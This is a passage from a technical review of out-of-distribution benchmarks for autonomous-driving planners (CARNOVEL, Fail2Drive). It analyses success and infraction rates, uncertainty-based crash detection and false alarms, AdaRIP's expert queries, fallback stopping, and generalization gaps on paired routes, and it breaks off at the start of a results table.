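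DGP leads in three of the four families. Its lead over RIP-MA in Hills is small, and its most impressive result is 80% in Roundabouts. DGP's ± figures fit five rounds, so the 80% is probably 20 successes in 25 episodes. The ± figure for Roundabouts, 14.14, fits only three rounds with four successes, one with three and one with five. If that is right, all five roundabouts are solvable, which RIP's results left open.

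DGP is not clearly safer than RIP-WCM. It committed no infractions in Hills and fewer per kilometre than RIP-WCM in AbnormalTurns (1.49 against 4.91), but more in BusyTown (5.51 against 3.17) and about the same in Roundabouts (4.44 against 4.32). Francis and colleagues count collisions and lane invasions, while the 2020 paper counts accidents and breaches of traffic rules, so the two sets of rates may not be comparable.

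DGP's inputs may explain much of the roundabout result. The planner receives a sequence of points along its route, fits a smooth curve through them, and chooses goals relative to that curve. A goal 20 metres further along the route with no sideways offset is as sensible on a roundabout as on a straight road, because the curve already bends around the circle. RIP gets a goal position and has to choose a path to it that suits the road. Moving from a right-angled junction to a roundabout is therefore a much smaller change for DGP than for RIP.

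This is a legitimate way to build a robust planner, since real navigation systems can supply such routes. But it means the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the task into modules. Francis and colleagues give no scores for RIP with the same route points, or for DGP without them.

The DGP paper apparently did not rerun the older planners. It lists LbC's average distance in Hills as 514 m, but the 2020 paper has 541 m, which looks like a copying error. DGP ran in CARLA 0.9.6, the version the CARNOVEL code requires, so the simulator probably doesn't confound the comparison.

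The two papers may have used the same routes. DGP and RIP-WCM drove similar distances in AbnormalTurns and Hills, as they should if the routes were the same. In Roundabouts, however, DGP averaged 126 m and succeeded in 80% of episodes, while RIP-WCM averaged 217 m and succeeded in 42%. RIP-WCM's unsuccessful cars may have missed their exits and driven on, as the LbC planners seem to have done at turns. The start or end points may also have differed between the two papers. Scores and paths for each task would show which explanation is correct, but both papers report only averages for each family.

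Other published CARNOVEL scores are hard to find. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a robustness benchmark for predicting the paths of road users, cites CARNOVEL as earlier work on unfamiliar road layouts but creates its own shifts in layout and behaviour.

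## Failing gracefully: detection, recovery and adaptation

CARNOVEL's success rate counts a car that stops short of a roundabout as a failure, just like one that crashes on it, because neither reaches its destination. Stopping there would be a graceful failure, meaning that the planner harms no one when it ends an episode it can't complete. Handing over control is another way to do this. Graceful degradation, by contrast, means that an average score falls only modestly as the test scenes become less like the training data.

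A planner can have either property without the other. In this invented example, two planners each drive 100 episodes on ordinary roads and 100 in new kinds of scene.

| Planner | Scenes | Arrives | Stops safely | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Ordinary | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| Cautious | New | 40 | 59 | 1 |
| Bold | Ordinary | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Bold | New | 80 | 0 | 20 |

In new scenes, the cautious planner's success rate drops by 50 points and the bold planner's by only 10. A ranking by success rate would put the bold planner first, even though all its failures in these scenes are crashes and 59 of the cautious planner's 60 failures harm nobody.

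Something similar happened in a real test. *AutoAgent0* (2026) adds safety checks to existing planners without retraining them. On Fail2Drive, a set of rules examines each plan for collisions and other faults, and the car brakes if no plan passes. Further stages correct the list of detected objects and search for a way past the obstacle. These are the results for the planner SparseDriveV2, averaged over ordinary and altered routes:

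| Version | Success (%) | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4 | 0.445 |
| With plan checks and braking | 60.0 | 0.095 |
| With corrected object detection as well | 74.0 | 0.050 |
| With a search for a way past as well | 83.4 | 0.145 |

The plan checks alone removed nearly four fifths of the collisions, while the success rate fell slightly. The last stage raised success by 9 points but nearly tripled collisions, because the car tried to pass obstacles it would otherwise have waited behind. A benchmark therefore needs to report both success and safety, since one can improve while the other gets worse.

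### CARNOVEL's three extra scores

Filos and colleagues saw that success and infraction rates don't directly measure how a planner copes with novelty, so they defined three more scores.

**Detection score.** This is the correlation between a model's uncertainty and its infractions, using time windows of four seconds. The paper doesn't specify the type of correlation. In the simplest version, each window either contains an infraction or doesn't, and

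detection score = (ū₁ − ū₀) × √(p(1 − p)) ÷ s

where ū₁ and ū₀ are the average uncertainties in windows with and without an infraction, p is the share of windows with one, and s is the standard deviation of the uncertainty over all windows.

Despite its name, this score measures how well a method predicts trouble rather than how well it detects novelty. Every CARNOVEL task is novel by design, so a perfect novelty detector would give high readings throughout, and these would correlate with infractions hardly at all. Predicting trouble is arguably more useful. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that an unfamiliar input may be harmless and a familiar one dangerous.

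The detection score also depends on how often the planner commits infractions. Suppose the average uncertainty is two within-group standard deviations higher in windows with an infraction than in windows without one. The correlation between uncertainty and infractions is then 0.71 if half the windows contain an infraction, but only 0.20 if 1% do. A better planner can therefore get a lower detection score even if its uncertainty signal is equally informative.

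**Recovery score.** This is the percentage of successful manoeuvres in novel scenes where planners that ignore uncertainty fail:

recovery score = scenes where the planner succeeds and the baselines fail ÷ scenes where the baselines fail

Filos and colleagues state that RIP's recovery score is higher than the baselines', but they give no value. The published success rates provide a range, assuming that the planners faced the same scenes. In Roundabouts, DIM failed in 80% of episodes and RIP-WCM succeeded in 42%, so RIP-WCM recovered between 27.5% and 52.5% of DIM's failures. The lower figure (22 of 80 failures per 100 episodes) applies if RIP-WCM succeeded wherever DIM did, and the higher figure (42 of 80) applies if their successes never coincided.

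The recovery score can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. In AbnormalTurns, RIP-WCM's score against DIM could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Against LbC, its score is 87.1%, the same as its success rate, because LbC failed every episode there. The definition doesn't specify whether one baseline or all of them must fail in a scene.

The paper also states that a method oblivious to novelty should have a recovery score of zero. LbC-GT has no measure of uncertainty, yet it succeeded in 65% of BusyTown episodes, while DIM failed in 53%. Even if LbC-GT succeeded in every episode where DIM did, it recovered at least 35% of DIM's failures. A positive recovery score therefore shows that a planner succeeded where another failed, possibly for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

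The **adaptation score** is the improvement in a planner's success rate, S(n) − S(0), as a function of n, the number of demonstrations the expert gives during driving. Dividing it by n gives the average gain per demonstration, which is two percentage points for a planner that improves from 40% to 60% after ten demonstrations.

### Uncertainty four seconds before a crash

To test detection, Filos and colleagues collected 50 crash scenes for each method and looked up the uncertainty four seconds before impact. They report that RIP's variance, which measures disagreement between its models, was a useful warning, but that DIM's negative log-likelihood, which is high when its single model assigns the plan a low probability, was not. Their evidence is a plot, and they give no correlation or detection rate in the text.

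The four seconds come from research on how quickly drivers react. At 30 km/h, a car travels 33 metres in that time. Braking at 6 m/s² would stop it in 1.4 seconds and less than 6 metres, leaving 2.6 seconds for a person or program to respond.

DIM fails because its planner searches for a plan to which its model assigns high probability, and it will often find one even where the model has no relevant data. With only one model, there is no other estimate to compare that probability against.

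However, each method contributed its own 50 crashes, and DIM's may have been harder to predict. A fairer test would compare both signals on the same crashes. RIP's ensemble could supply both signals, since its models also give an average likelihood for every plan.

The test also needs a simple baseline, such as the car's speed or whether it is about to turn. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani (2026) trained monitors to predict when the planner VAD would make a large error, measured by distance from the recorded path. A monitor that used VAD's internal values had an AUROC of 0.868, while one that used only the car's state, the route command and the planned path had 0.924. RIP's variance might likewise add little to information already available without an ensemble.

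Internal signals can also be missing when they are most needed. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* that driving policies with good closed-loop results often failed to form timely predictions of surrounding vehicles during near-collisions.

Xiong and colleagues compared general uncertainty measures with RiskMonitor, a small network that learns which of a planner's outputs precede a collision. On nuScenes, a dataset of real driving, they tested how well each method identified UniAD plans that would bring the car within a metre of another road user. Monte Carlo dropout had an AUROC of 64.0%. Five separately trained copies of the planner, voting with a hand-written collision rule, reached 81.5%, and the best version of RiskMonitor reached 90.3%. In a closed-loop simulator, dropout's AUROC fell to 50.4%, about the same as guessing. The study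 did not test RIP's variance, but its results suggest that a signal designed for collisions predicts them better than a general measure of uncertainty.

### What crash scenes leave out

Fifty crash scenes can show how often an alarm would sound before a crash, but measuring the rate of false alarms requires scenes without a crash.

Suppose a threshold is low enough that 45 of the 50 crash scenes exceed it, a detection rate of 90%. Suppose also that a crash follows 1% of all four-second windows. In 10,000 windows, or about 11 hours of driving, there are then 100 crashes and the alarm catches 90. The number of false alarms depends on how many harmless windows exceed the same threshold:

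| Harmless windows above the threshold | False alarms | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms followed by a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9 | 48% |
| 10% | 990 | 89 | 8% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 446 | 2% |

All three rows are compatible with the same 50 crash scenes, so those scenes can't distinguish a fairly good alarm from a useless one. In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of windows before a crash, then

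P(crash | alarm) = dp ÷ [dp + f(1 − p)]

A 1% crash rate is also far too high for a car on public roads. If a crash follows one window in 10,000, the alarm in the middle row gives about 1,000 false warnings for every correct one.

Recent studies have measured high false-alarm rates. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for SimLingo, a camera-based planner, in three Fail2Drive scenario families. A vision-language model (a network that processes both images and text) receives the camera image with the planned path drawn on it and classifies the path as safe or unsafe. Unaided, one such model flagged only 4.6% of the paths that led to a collision within 2.5 seconds.

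The team then applied conformal prediction, which sets an alarm threshold from examples with known outcomes. They chose a threshold that would flag 90% of paths that had caused collisions, giving more weight to examples that resembled the current scene. The monitor now caught 89.6% of dangerous paths in the test, but also raised an alarm on 51.8% of the safe ones. Of 15,321 test frames, 2,489 were dangerous, so about 2,230 alarms were correct and 6,650 were false. If only 1% of frames had been dangerous, fewer than 2% of alarms would have been correct.

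The formal guarantee limits missed dangers but not false alarms. It also assumes that the examples and test cases come from the same distribution, and a new kind of scene breaks that assumption. Marques and colleagues didn't use any scenario in both the examples and the test, but they drew both from the same three families, so their result doesn't show that the alarm would work in a fourth family.

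*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) tried to detect failures from a planner's uncertainty on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans without feeding the results back to the planner. The best measure caught 62.8% of failures, with an overall accuracy of 73.6%. Since 15.6% of the frames were failures, it must also have flagged about 24% of the other frames, and two thirds of its alarms were false. A detector that never raised an alarm would have had a higher accuracy, 84.4%, but would have caught no failures.

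Counting false alarms frame by frame can exaggerate how common they are, because one harmless situation may trigger many in a row. Xiong and colleagues therefore counted each run of consecutive alarms as one event. With one false event every two minutes, RiskMonitor detected 34–54% of collision episodes, depending on the planner. With one every 30 seconds, it detected 71–84%. The test data covered only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure rates that might be acceptable in a real car, such as one false alarm per hour.

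### AdaRIP: learning from the expert on the road

A planner that detects trouble can ask for help and learn from the answer. Filos and colleagues built this into adaptive robust imitative planning (AdaRIP), an extension of RIP. At each step, it does the following:

1. It chooses a plan as RIP does, and computes the variance of the models' ratings for that plan.
2. If the variance is below a threshold τ, the car follows the plan.
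3. If the variance is above τ, AdaRIP asks the expert for a plan and the car follows that one instead.
4. It stores the observation and the expert's plan in a buffer, and updates its models on the buffer before driving on.

AdaRIP uses its own uncertainty to determine when to query the expert, which should take less of the expert's time than DAgger, where the expert labels every situation the learner reaches. In the CARNOVEL experiments, the expert was CARLA's autopilot.

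AdaRIP sets τ on validation data so that the alarm misses only a chosen share of dangerous cases. As in the example above, this doesn't limit the number of unnecessary queries. Accepting some missed dangers is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that AdaRIP adapts "without compromising safety". When all its models make the same error, the variance stays low, so AdaRIP sends no query and the models receive no correction.

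Filos and colleagues tested AdaRIP on the CARNOVEL tasks where RIP had done worst. Success rose with the number of demonstrations, so the adaptation score was positive. They also show examples in which RIP detects that a scene is new but still fails, while AdaRIP requests help and then produces confident, safe plans in the same kind of scene.

This shows that the models can learn from demonstrations of the task they are tested on. But once the expert has driven a roundabout, that roundabout is no longer out of distribution. Testing on other roundabouts would show whether what AdaRIP learned generalizes. The definition of the score also doesn't specify whether the expert can still take over during the scored drives. If it can, some of the successes are due to the expert.

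The text does not compare requesting demonstrations when the model is uncertain with requesting the same number at random moments. Without that comparison, the rising success rate shows that demonstrations help, but not that uncertainty is a good way to choose them.

According to the paper, AdaRIP is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while learning new ones. The models train on a buffer of new scenes, so nothing in the update preserves their handling of ordinary junctions. Mixing in some of the original Town01 demonstrations might help. CARNOVEL can't reveal this problem because it has no ordinary tasks on which to retest the planner.

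AdaRIP also needs more demonstrations than a practical system should. The paper suggests that better techniques for learning from a few examples could replace its update method.

*Centaur* adapts without an expert. It groups a planner's candidate paths into five directions, from sharp left to sharp right, and adds up the scores in each group. If several directions have similar totals, the planner is uncertain. *Centaur* then adjusts the network slightly so that its scores favour fewer directions. On NAVSIM, this raised the planner's overall score from 90.3 to 92.6. On seven difficult roundabout scenes, it raised the score from 32.6 to 76.5, while human drivers scored 96.4.

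That is an impressive gain, though seven scenes is a very small sample. The adjustment makes the planner more decisive but adds no information about the correct direction, so it can help only if the scores already contain the right answer. Sima and colleagues show a case in which the planner was confidently wrong and the adjustment changed nothing.

### Handing over to a driver

In the AdaRIP experiments, a competent expert is always available and answers each query with a plan immediately. In a real car, the human driver may be looking elsewhere, and some cars won't have a driver. If an alarm precedes 90% of crashes and the driver is ready in time in 70% of those cases, handing over control can prevent at most 63% of crashes.

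It makes more sense for a benchmark to report handovers separately from successes and failures, and to record what happened next. Counting every handover as a success would give 100% to a planner that handed over at the start of each drive, while counting every handover as a failure would give a planner no credit for asking for help in time. A handover is a graceful failure if somebody takes control safely, but if no driver is ready, it is only a warning before an uncontrolled failure.

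At 89 false alarms per hour, the car would interrupt its driver about every 40 seconds. The driver would have to pay constant attention, which removes much of the benefit of automation. Sima and colleagues object similarly to conservative fallback systems, which they expect to rely too heavily on human intervention.

An alarm can also come too late. *Diffusion-SAFE* (2025) studies handover in the other direction, from a human driver to software. It failed in 7.0% of simulated runs, mostly on tracks with abrupt, sharp turns. By the time the risk score crossed its threshold, the software's short prediction horizon left too little time to recover. A lower threshold would have triggered the alarm earlier but also caused more false alarms.

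### When stopping isn't safe

The simplest fallback for a car without a driver is to stop. Xiong and colleagues tested this in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that renders dangerous scenes from real recordings. When RiskMonitor predicted a collision, the car braked to a standstill and stayed there. UniAD's overall collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%.

The benefit depended on what the car was about to hit. With a stationary object ahead, the collision rate fell from 36.6% to 0.6%, and with a vehicle coming from the side, from 70.0% to 14.8%. With a vehicle approaching quickly from the front, it fell only from 85.2% to 55.6%. Stopping removes the car's own speed but not the other vehicle's, and a stationary car can't steer out of the way. Every scene in NeuroNCAP is dangerous, so the test can't measure the drawbacks of stopping unnecessarily.

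The Fail2Drive results in *AutoAgent0* do show that drawback. One monitor slowed SparseDriveV2 whenever the scores of its candidate plans suggested uncertainty. Across 80 pairs of ordinary and altered routes, success fell from 75.0% to 60.0% on the ordinary routes and from 52.5% to 32.5% on the altered ones. The car still hit a pedestrian in the lane, because the monitor required three consecutive warnings before it intervened and the warning didn't last that long. Another system braked for an obstacle in time but then stayed behind it until the episode timed out.

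*Centaur*'s fallback system, which replaced uncertain plans with one of 20 standard safe paths, was more cautious still. It raised the no-collision score from 98.4 to 99.7 but cut the progress score from 86.5 to 8.2. The failure-detection figures imply alarms in only about 30% of frames. If the fallback had replaced only those plans, the other 70% of frames would have kept average progress above 56, so it must have intervened far more often.

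A stopped car's safety also depends on the drivers behind it. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes a planner in a simulator where other vehicles replay their recorded movements. Making the car stop in the same place and for as long as the human driver had brought no clear improvement. A car that stopped on time but set off late was hit by the vehicle behind. This is partly a fault of the simulation, since a real driver would usually have braked. But a stop in a moving lane is safe only if other drivers react to it, so a benchmark that counts stopping as a graceful failure has to keep the simulation running afterwards, with traffic that can respond.

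## The generalization gap on paired routes

TCP, a planner that drives from a single front camera, failed on 69% of the altered routes in Fail2Drive and 61% of their unaltered counterparts. It drives badly on these roads even when the scene is familiar, which its score on the altered routes alone would not show.

A planner can do badly on a novel task because the junction is awkward, the traffic is heavy or the manoeuvre is hard for any driver. CARNOVEL can't separate these causes from novelty, because its tasks have no ordinary versions. In a paired test, the planner drives the same stretch of road twice, once with a familiar scene and once with part of the scene changed. Subtracting one score from the other largely removes the effect of everything the two drives share:

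altered score − ordinary score = effect of novelty + effect of any extra difficulty + chance

Comparing scores on paired routes cancels out the effects of the road and the traffic, but the difference still includes any difficulty the change would add even for a driver who has seen it many times before.

### How Fail2Drive builds its pairs

Gerstenecker and colleagues made 100 pairs of routes in Town 13, averaging 219 metres in length. Each pair has an ordinary route, with a standard CARLA event or no event, and an altered version. The altered version keeps the same road, starting positions and traffic destinations, but adds or changes one thing. The alterations come from 17 new scenario classes in four categories.

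| Category | Classes | Examples of the change | Ordinary twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding unfamiliar obstacles | 3 | A car parked at an odd angle, a construction site with parts missing, unfamiliar objects in the lane | A standard parked car or construction site |
| Slowing or stopping | 5 | An animal in place of a pedestrian, a stop sign partly covered by snow, a braking car without brake lights | The same event in its standard form |
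| New behaviours | 4 | A fully blocked road, a wall across the road, pedestrians walking in the lane, a pedestrian crossing beside a construction site | An empty road, or the construction site without the pedestrian |
| Irrelevant objects | 5 | A construction site beside the road, a crowd on the pavement, a picture of a child on a bus stop | The same drive without the object |

The "in-distribution" label refers to the kind of event, not the map. Town 13 is CARLA's validation map, so its streets may be new to a planner, but they are equally new on both routes in a pair.

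According to *AutoAgent0*, a Fail2Drive route counts as a success only if the car finishes with no infractions other than driving too slowly or straying outside the route's lanes. Timeouts count as failures. On the blocked roads, the obstacle disappears after 60 seconds, so a car that stops and waits can still succeed.

Researchers can make more pairs with the Fail2Drive toolbox. It contains a modified build of CARLA 0.9.15 with extra objects, including 17 animated animals, four walls and several damaged stop signs. Users can change the settings of existing scenarios without editing their code. They can also drag objects onto a map and rotate them on Gerstenecker and colleagues' project page, and then drive through the scene in the simulator.

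Users check that a new scene is solvable by running PDMLite-F2D, which Gerstenecker and colleagues built by extending the rule-based expert PDM-Lite to the new scenarios. It drove each of the benchmark's 100 altered routes three times and succeeded in 95.3% of the 300 drives. The 14 failures could include all three drives on at most four routes, so a program that knows the simulator's true state can solve at least 96 of the 100.

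Entrants are not allowed to train on the benchmark's routes, scenario definitions or objects, but they can use models pretrained on other data, such as images from the internet. That data probably included pictures of deer and hay bales, so the benchmark's scenes may not be entirely new to a planner built on such a model, even though its CARLA training did not include them.

### Computing the gap

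The generalization gap is the relative change in a score S:

gap = 100 × (S_altered − S_ordinary) ÷ S_ordinary

SimLingo, a vision-language model that drives from one front camera, succeeded in 79.3% of drives on ordinary routes and 55.0% on altered ones. It lost 24.3 percentage points, and its gap is

100 × (55.0 − 79.3) ÷ 79.3 = −30.6%

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned planners and the expert, averaging each result over three random seeds.

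| Planner | Main input | Ordinary success (%) | Altered success (%) | Fall (points) | Relative fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | 7.7 | 19.7 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | 8.7 | 24.0 |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | 14.0 | 19.8 |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR | 78.5 | 61.1 | 17.4 | 22.2 |
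| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 | 27.0 | 31.8 |
| PDMLite-F2D (expert) | True simulator state | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The seven learned planners' scores fell by an average of 22.8% on the altered routes relative to the ordinary ones. PlanT 2.0, a privileged planner that is given the exact position of every object, did best of the seven on ordinary routes, but it still did worse on the altered ones, where TransFuser++ overtook it.

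The paper describes the gap as a comparison within each pair, but its published figures match the formula applied to the two averages. Calculating the gap pair by pair would require dividing by zero whenever a planner never succeeded on the ordinary route in a pair.

Averages also don't show how many outcomes changed. SimLingo's fall of 24.3 points could mean that, per 100 pairs, it lost 24.3 successes and gained none. It could also have lost 45 and gained 20.7 by succeeding on altered routes whose ordinary versions it had failed. SimLingo therefore failed the altered versions of between 31% and 57% of the ordinary routes on which it had succeeded. Route-by-route results would narrow this range.

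Chance could explain the small gaps more easily than the large ones. If we conservatively count the three drives on each route as one, and assume that a planner's results on the two paired routes are unrelated, the standard error of SimLingo's fall is about 6 points, a quarter of the fall. For Orion, the standard error is about 7 points, which is larger than its fall of 6.0. Pairing usually reduces this error, because a road that is hard for a planner lowers both scores, but the published averages don't show by how much.

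Running a route again with the same seed can still produce a different result. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, ran one CARLA scene five times with a fixed seed and got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics engine diverged.

### Which changes cost the most

For each category, Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the driving score (DS) and the success rate (SR) into their harmonic mean:

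HM = 2 × DS × SR ÷ (DS + SR)

On the altered routes, SimLingo has a driving score of 71.7 and a success rate of 55.0, and the harmonic mean of the two is 62.2. The next table gives the relative change in this mean for the four planners that did best on ordinary routes.

| Category | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New behaviours | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% | −53.6% |
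| Avoiding unfamiliar obstacles | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% | −33.6% |
| Slowing or stopping | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% | −7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% | −4.4% |

The planners did fairly well when an unfamiliar object required ordinary braking. In the animal scenes, HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD often classified animals with clearly visible, human-like legs as pedestrians and drew the bounding box around the legs. This generalization is useful, but it depends on the animal's shape.

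The type of vehicle involved also matters. In one class of scenario, another vehicle takes priority at a junction even though the car under test has the right of way. CARLA's standard version always uses an emergency vehicle. When an ordinary car did the same thing, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions, although its movement gave them the same reason to brake.

SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios when textures such as snow or stickers covered part of the sign. It still recognized the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counts as an infraction. The scores alone don't distinguish this error from driving straight through.

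Steering around an unfamiliar obstacle was much harder than slowing or stopping. The four planners had harmonic means between 11 and 23 on routes with custom obstacles, even when the obstacles were large and clearly visible. Many of these objects come from the same source as CARLA's standard ones, so an unfamiliar graphical style is unlikely to be the main problem. The ordinary versions of these routes were also difficult, with harmonic means of about 56 to 68 implied by the published declines, compared with 75 to 92 for slowing or stopping.

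HiP-AD and TransFuser++ made a related perception error with cars parked at odd angles. They often detected the car but predicted the orientation that parked cars usually have in CARLA. TransFuser++ sometimes drove around the car despite this error.

### Shortcuts at construction sites

Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that accompanied the right answer in training but is not the reason for it. The altered construction sites test for this by removing some of the usual equipment while leaving an obstacle to avoid.

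PlanT 2.0 had a harmonic mean of 100 at standard sites, but 0 when the cones were removed and only the large warning sign remained. It received the sign's exact position, so it can't have failed to detect the obstacle. The cones apparently triggered its lane change.

The irrelevant-object routes test the reverse case, in which something resembling the cue is present but nothing blocks the lane. When a single mailbox stood on the centreline, about where a cone might stand, PlanT 2.0 made a large evasive manoeuvre. It also swerved for a construction site entirely in the next lane. These unnecessary lane changes, together with its failure to change lanes when it needed to, are strong evidence that PlanT 2.0 relies on a shortcut.

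TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0 when the main warning sign was missing. This evidence is weaker because a score of 33 means it already performed poorly at standard sites. Its score also fell by only 2.2% on the irrelevant-object routes, so a misplaced construction site rarely affected its driving. The sign may be necessary but not sufficient for its lane change.

SimLingo fell from 76 to 56 at the altered sites. Gerstenecker and colleagues infer from the contrast between the two planners that TransFuser++ had learned the LiDAR pattern of a standard construction site. That is plausible, but they also differ in their networks and training. A more direct test would keep the camera image unchanged and remove only the sign's laser returns.

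In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat and colleagues isolate a cue in another way. They placed 14 different objects by the road, one at a time, each extending half a metre into the lane and leaving about 8 metres of free road. A planner that attended only to free space should have treated them alike. TFv6, a later planner from the same family as TransFuser++, passed 12 of the objects cleanly in every run but refused to pass the vending machine and the plastic chair in two of three runs each. These four refusals in 42 runs suggest that the type of object affected the decision, but they are too few to establish it.

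### Blocked roads and picture walls

Where trucks, vans or hay bales fully block the road, the car has to stop and wait. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell by 69.5% on these roads, even though it had access to the obstacles' positions. TransFuser++ had the smallest fall, 26.7%, but still didn't stop reliably. In one example, it detected a vehicle blocking the road but planned to continue at full speed.

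That result can't be due to a failure to detect the vehicle. One explanation is that the standard scenarios contain only obstacles a car can get past, so the planner learned to pass stationary obstacles. But the demonstrations also contain many stops behind other vehicles, so the planner must have failed to apply that response here.

Familiar objects may make it easier for a planner to stop at a blocked road. Bulat and colleagues used two parked cars to narrow the gap on a road, testing 12 widths from 3.64 metres down to zero. They classed the four narrowest gaps as blocked and ran each planner three times at every width. TransFuser++ stopped in all 12 drives at the blocked widths, and HiP-AD stopped in 11. SimLingo stopped in none and hit the parked cars every time. The roads and layouts differ from Fail2Drive's, so the comparison is loose, but the results show that TransFuser++ and HiP-AD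 can stop at a blocked road in some circumstances.

The test also shows why success and driving scores should be considered separately. SimLingo averaged a driving score of 52.2 at the blocked widths, while the planners that always stopped averaged about 38 to 41. It lost points for its collisions but gained more by pushing through and completing more of the route. In Fail2Drive, the obstacle disappears after a minute, so a planner that waits also has a chance to complete the route.

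In the wall scenes, a large wall blocks the road, and on four of the five routes it has a picture of a road printed on it. HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0 all fell from a harmonic mean of around 100 to 0. In one case, SimLingo planned a path along the printed road and identified a vehicle in the picture. In another, it tried to change lanes around the wall and crashed.

The pictures can't explain all the failures. A harmonic mean of 0 means that a planner had no successful drives, so all four planners also failed on the route without a picture. TransFuser++ also has LiDAR, which measures the distance to a wall regardless of what is printed on it. The planners either failed to treat a flat wall as an obstacle or had no suitable response to it.

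A planner can make progress and still get a harmonic mean of 0. If its success rate is 0, the harmonic mean is 0 whether its driving score is 10 or 60. A car that hit the wall at speed therefore gets the same harmonic mean as one that braked and touched it gently.

When pedestrians walk along the road, the car should follow at a safe distance or overtake safely. In this scenario, SimLingo's harmonic mean fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it had a collision in 87% of cases. Its verbal descriptions of the scene often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there. SimLingo had learned to follow vehicles, which may have been the closest match in its training. It correctly slowed down, but came too close and hit the pedestrians when they paused.

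### How well the pairs isolate novelty

The paired routes in the new-behaviour category differ in difficulty as well as familiarity. In three of the four classes (blocked roads, walls and pedestrians in the lane), the ordinary route is clear and the altered route adds a hazard, which would make it harder even for a planner trained on that hazard. In the fourth class, the altered route adds a crossing pedestrian to a construction site. The average fall of 53.6% therefore reflects both the novelty and the added hazard.

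A better twin for the picture wall would require the same response for a familiar reason, such as a minute-long red light at the same place. If a planner waited at the light but drove into the wall, it probably failed because the wall was unfamiliar. Several other Fail2Drive classes work this way. An animal replaces a pedestrian and an ordinary car replaces an ambulance, so the correct response stays much the same.

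The expert's success fell by only 1.7 points on the altered routes, which is some evidence that they are not much harder. But Gerstenecker and colleagues had already adapted the expert to these scenarios, and it has information that most of the learned planners lack. Its score shows that a solution exists, but not how hard it is to find from camera images. Scores from people driving with only the planner's camera view would measure difficulty better, but the paper has none.

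The expert can also fail where other planners succeed. Bulat and colleagues moved a vending machine partly into the lane, always leaving at least 2.32 metres for a car 1.84 metres wide. The expert hit the machine in all 36 drives. HiP-AD passed cleanly in 20 of its 36 drives, and TransFuser++ in 8. A designer who relied on the expert would have discarded these scenes as unsolvable. Bulat and colleagues instead measure the gap to determine whether a car can pass.

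#### Weak planners and small gaps

A planner can have a small gap because its success rate was low to begin with. A car that never moves, for example, scores 0% on both kinds of route and so has no gap. Orion has the smallest relative fall of the seven planners, 11.5%, but succeeded in only 46% of altered drives. PlanT 2.0 has the largest, 31.8%, but succeeded in 58%. Choosing Orion over PlanT 2.0 for its smaller gap would mean choosing the planner that fails more often on both original and altered routes.

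Relative changes can also be unstable when the ordinary score is low. In the obstacle-avoidance category, UniAD's harmonic mean rose by 84% on the altered routes, but only from about 7 to 13, so UniAD was poor at avoiding obstacles in both conditions.

#### Points, percentages and failures

Two planners can rank differently depending on whether the drop in success rate is measured in percentage points or as a share of the original rate. UniAD lost 8.7 points and TransFuser++ lost 17.4, so UniAD looks twice as robust in points, which give the number of additional failures per hundred drives. But UniAD lost 24.0% of its original success rate and TransFuser++ lost 22.2%, so TransFuser++ looks slightly better in relative terms.

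Another option is to compare failure rates, though no single number can replace the two success rates. PlanT 2.0 failed in 15% of ordinary drives and 42% of altered ones, a 2.8-fold increase. Orion's failure rate rose only from 48% to 54%. This measure penalizes good planners heavily because they start with so few failures. Even the expert's failure rate rose by more than half, from 3.0% to 4.7%.

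The size of the generalization gap depends on the score used. For the seven learned planners, the average relative fall is 22.8% in success rate, 16.3% in harmonic mean and 8.6% in driving score. The driving score falls least because a failed drive still earns partial credit.

TCP's driving score fell by 0.8%, while its success rate fell by 19.7%. Its driving score on ordinary routes, 24.7, is also lower than its success rate of 39.1%, which looks impossible if every successful drive scores 100. The likely explanation is that TCP drives slowly, which loses points under CARLA's formula but doesn't prevent a success.

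#### The road stays the same

Fail2Drive keeps the road fixed within each pair, so it can't measure how planners handle an unfamiliar road. CARNOVEL does test this with roundabouts, hills and odd turns, though without a control. A planner with no gap on Fail2Drive, which includes obstacles such as a wall with a picture on it, might still fail at a roundabout, and the reverse is also possible.

Pairs of streets that differed only in the junction would combine the two approaches. But changing the junction also changes the route and how traffic moves, so the difference between the two scores would be harder to interpret.

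### BLUE and later planners

Several newer planners have better results than the original seven. *BLUE* presents a modified version of SimLingo and lists it alongside four other new entries.

| Planner | Ordinary success (%) | Altered success (%) | Fall (points) | Relative fall (%) |
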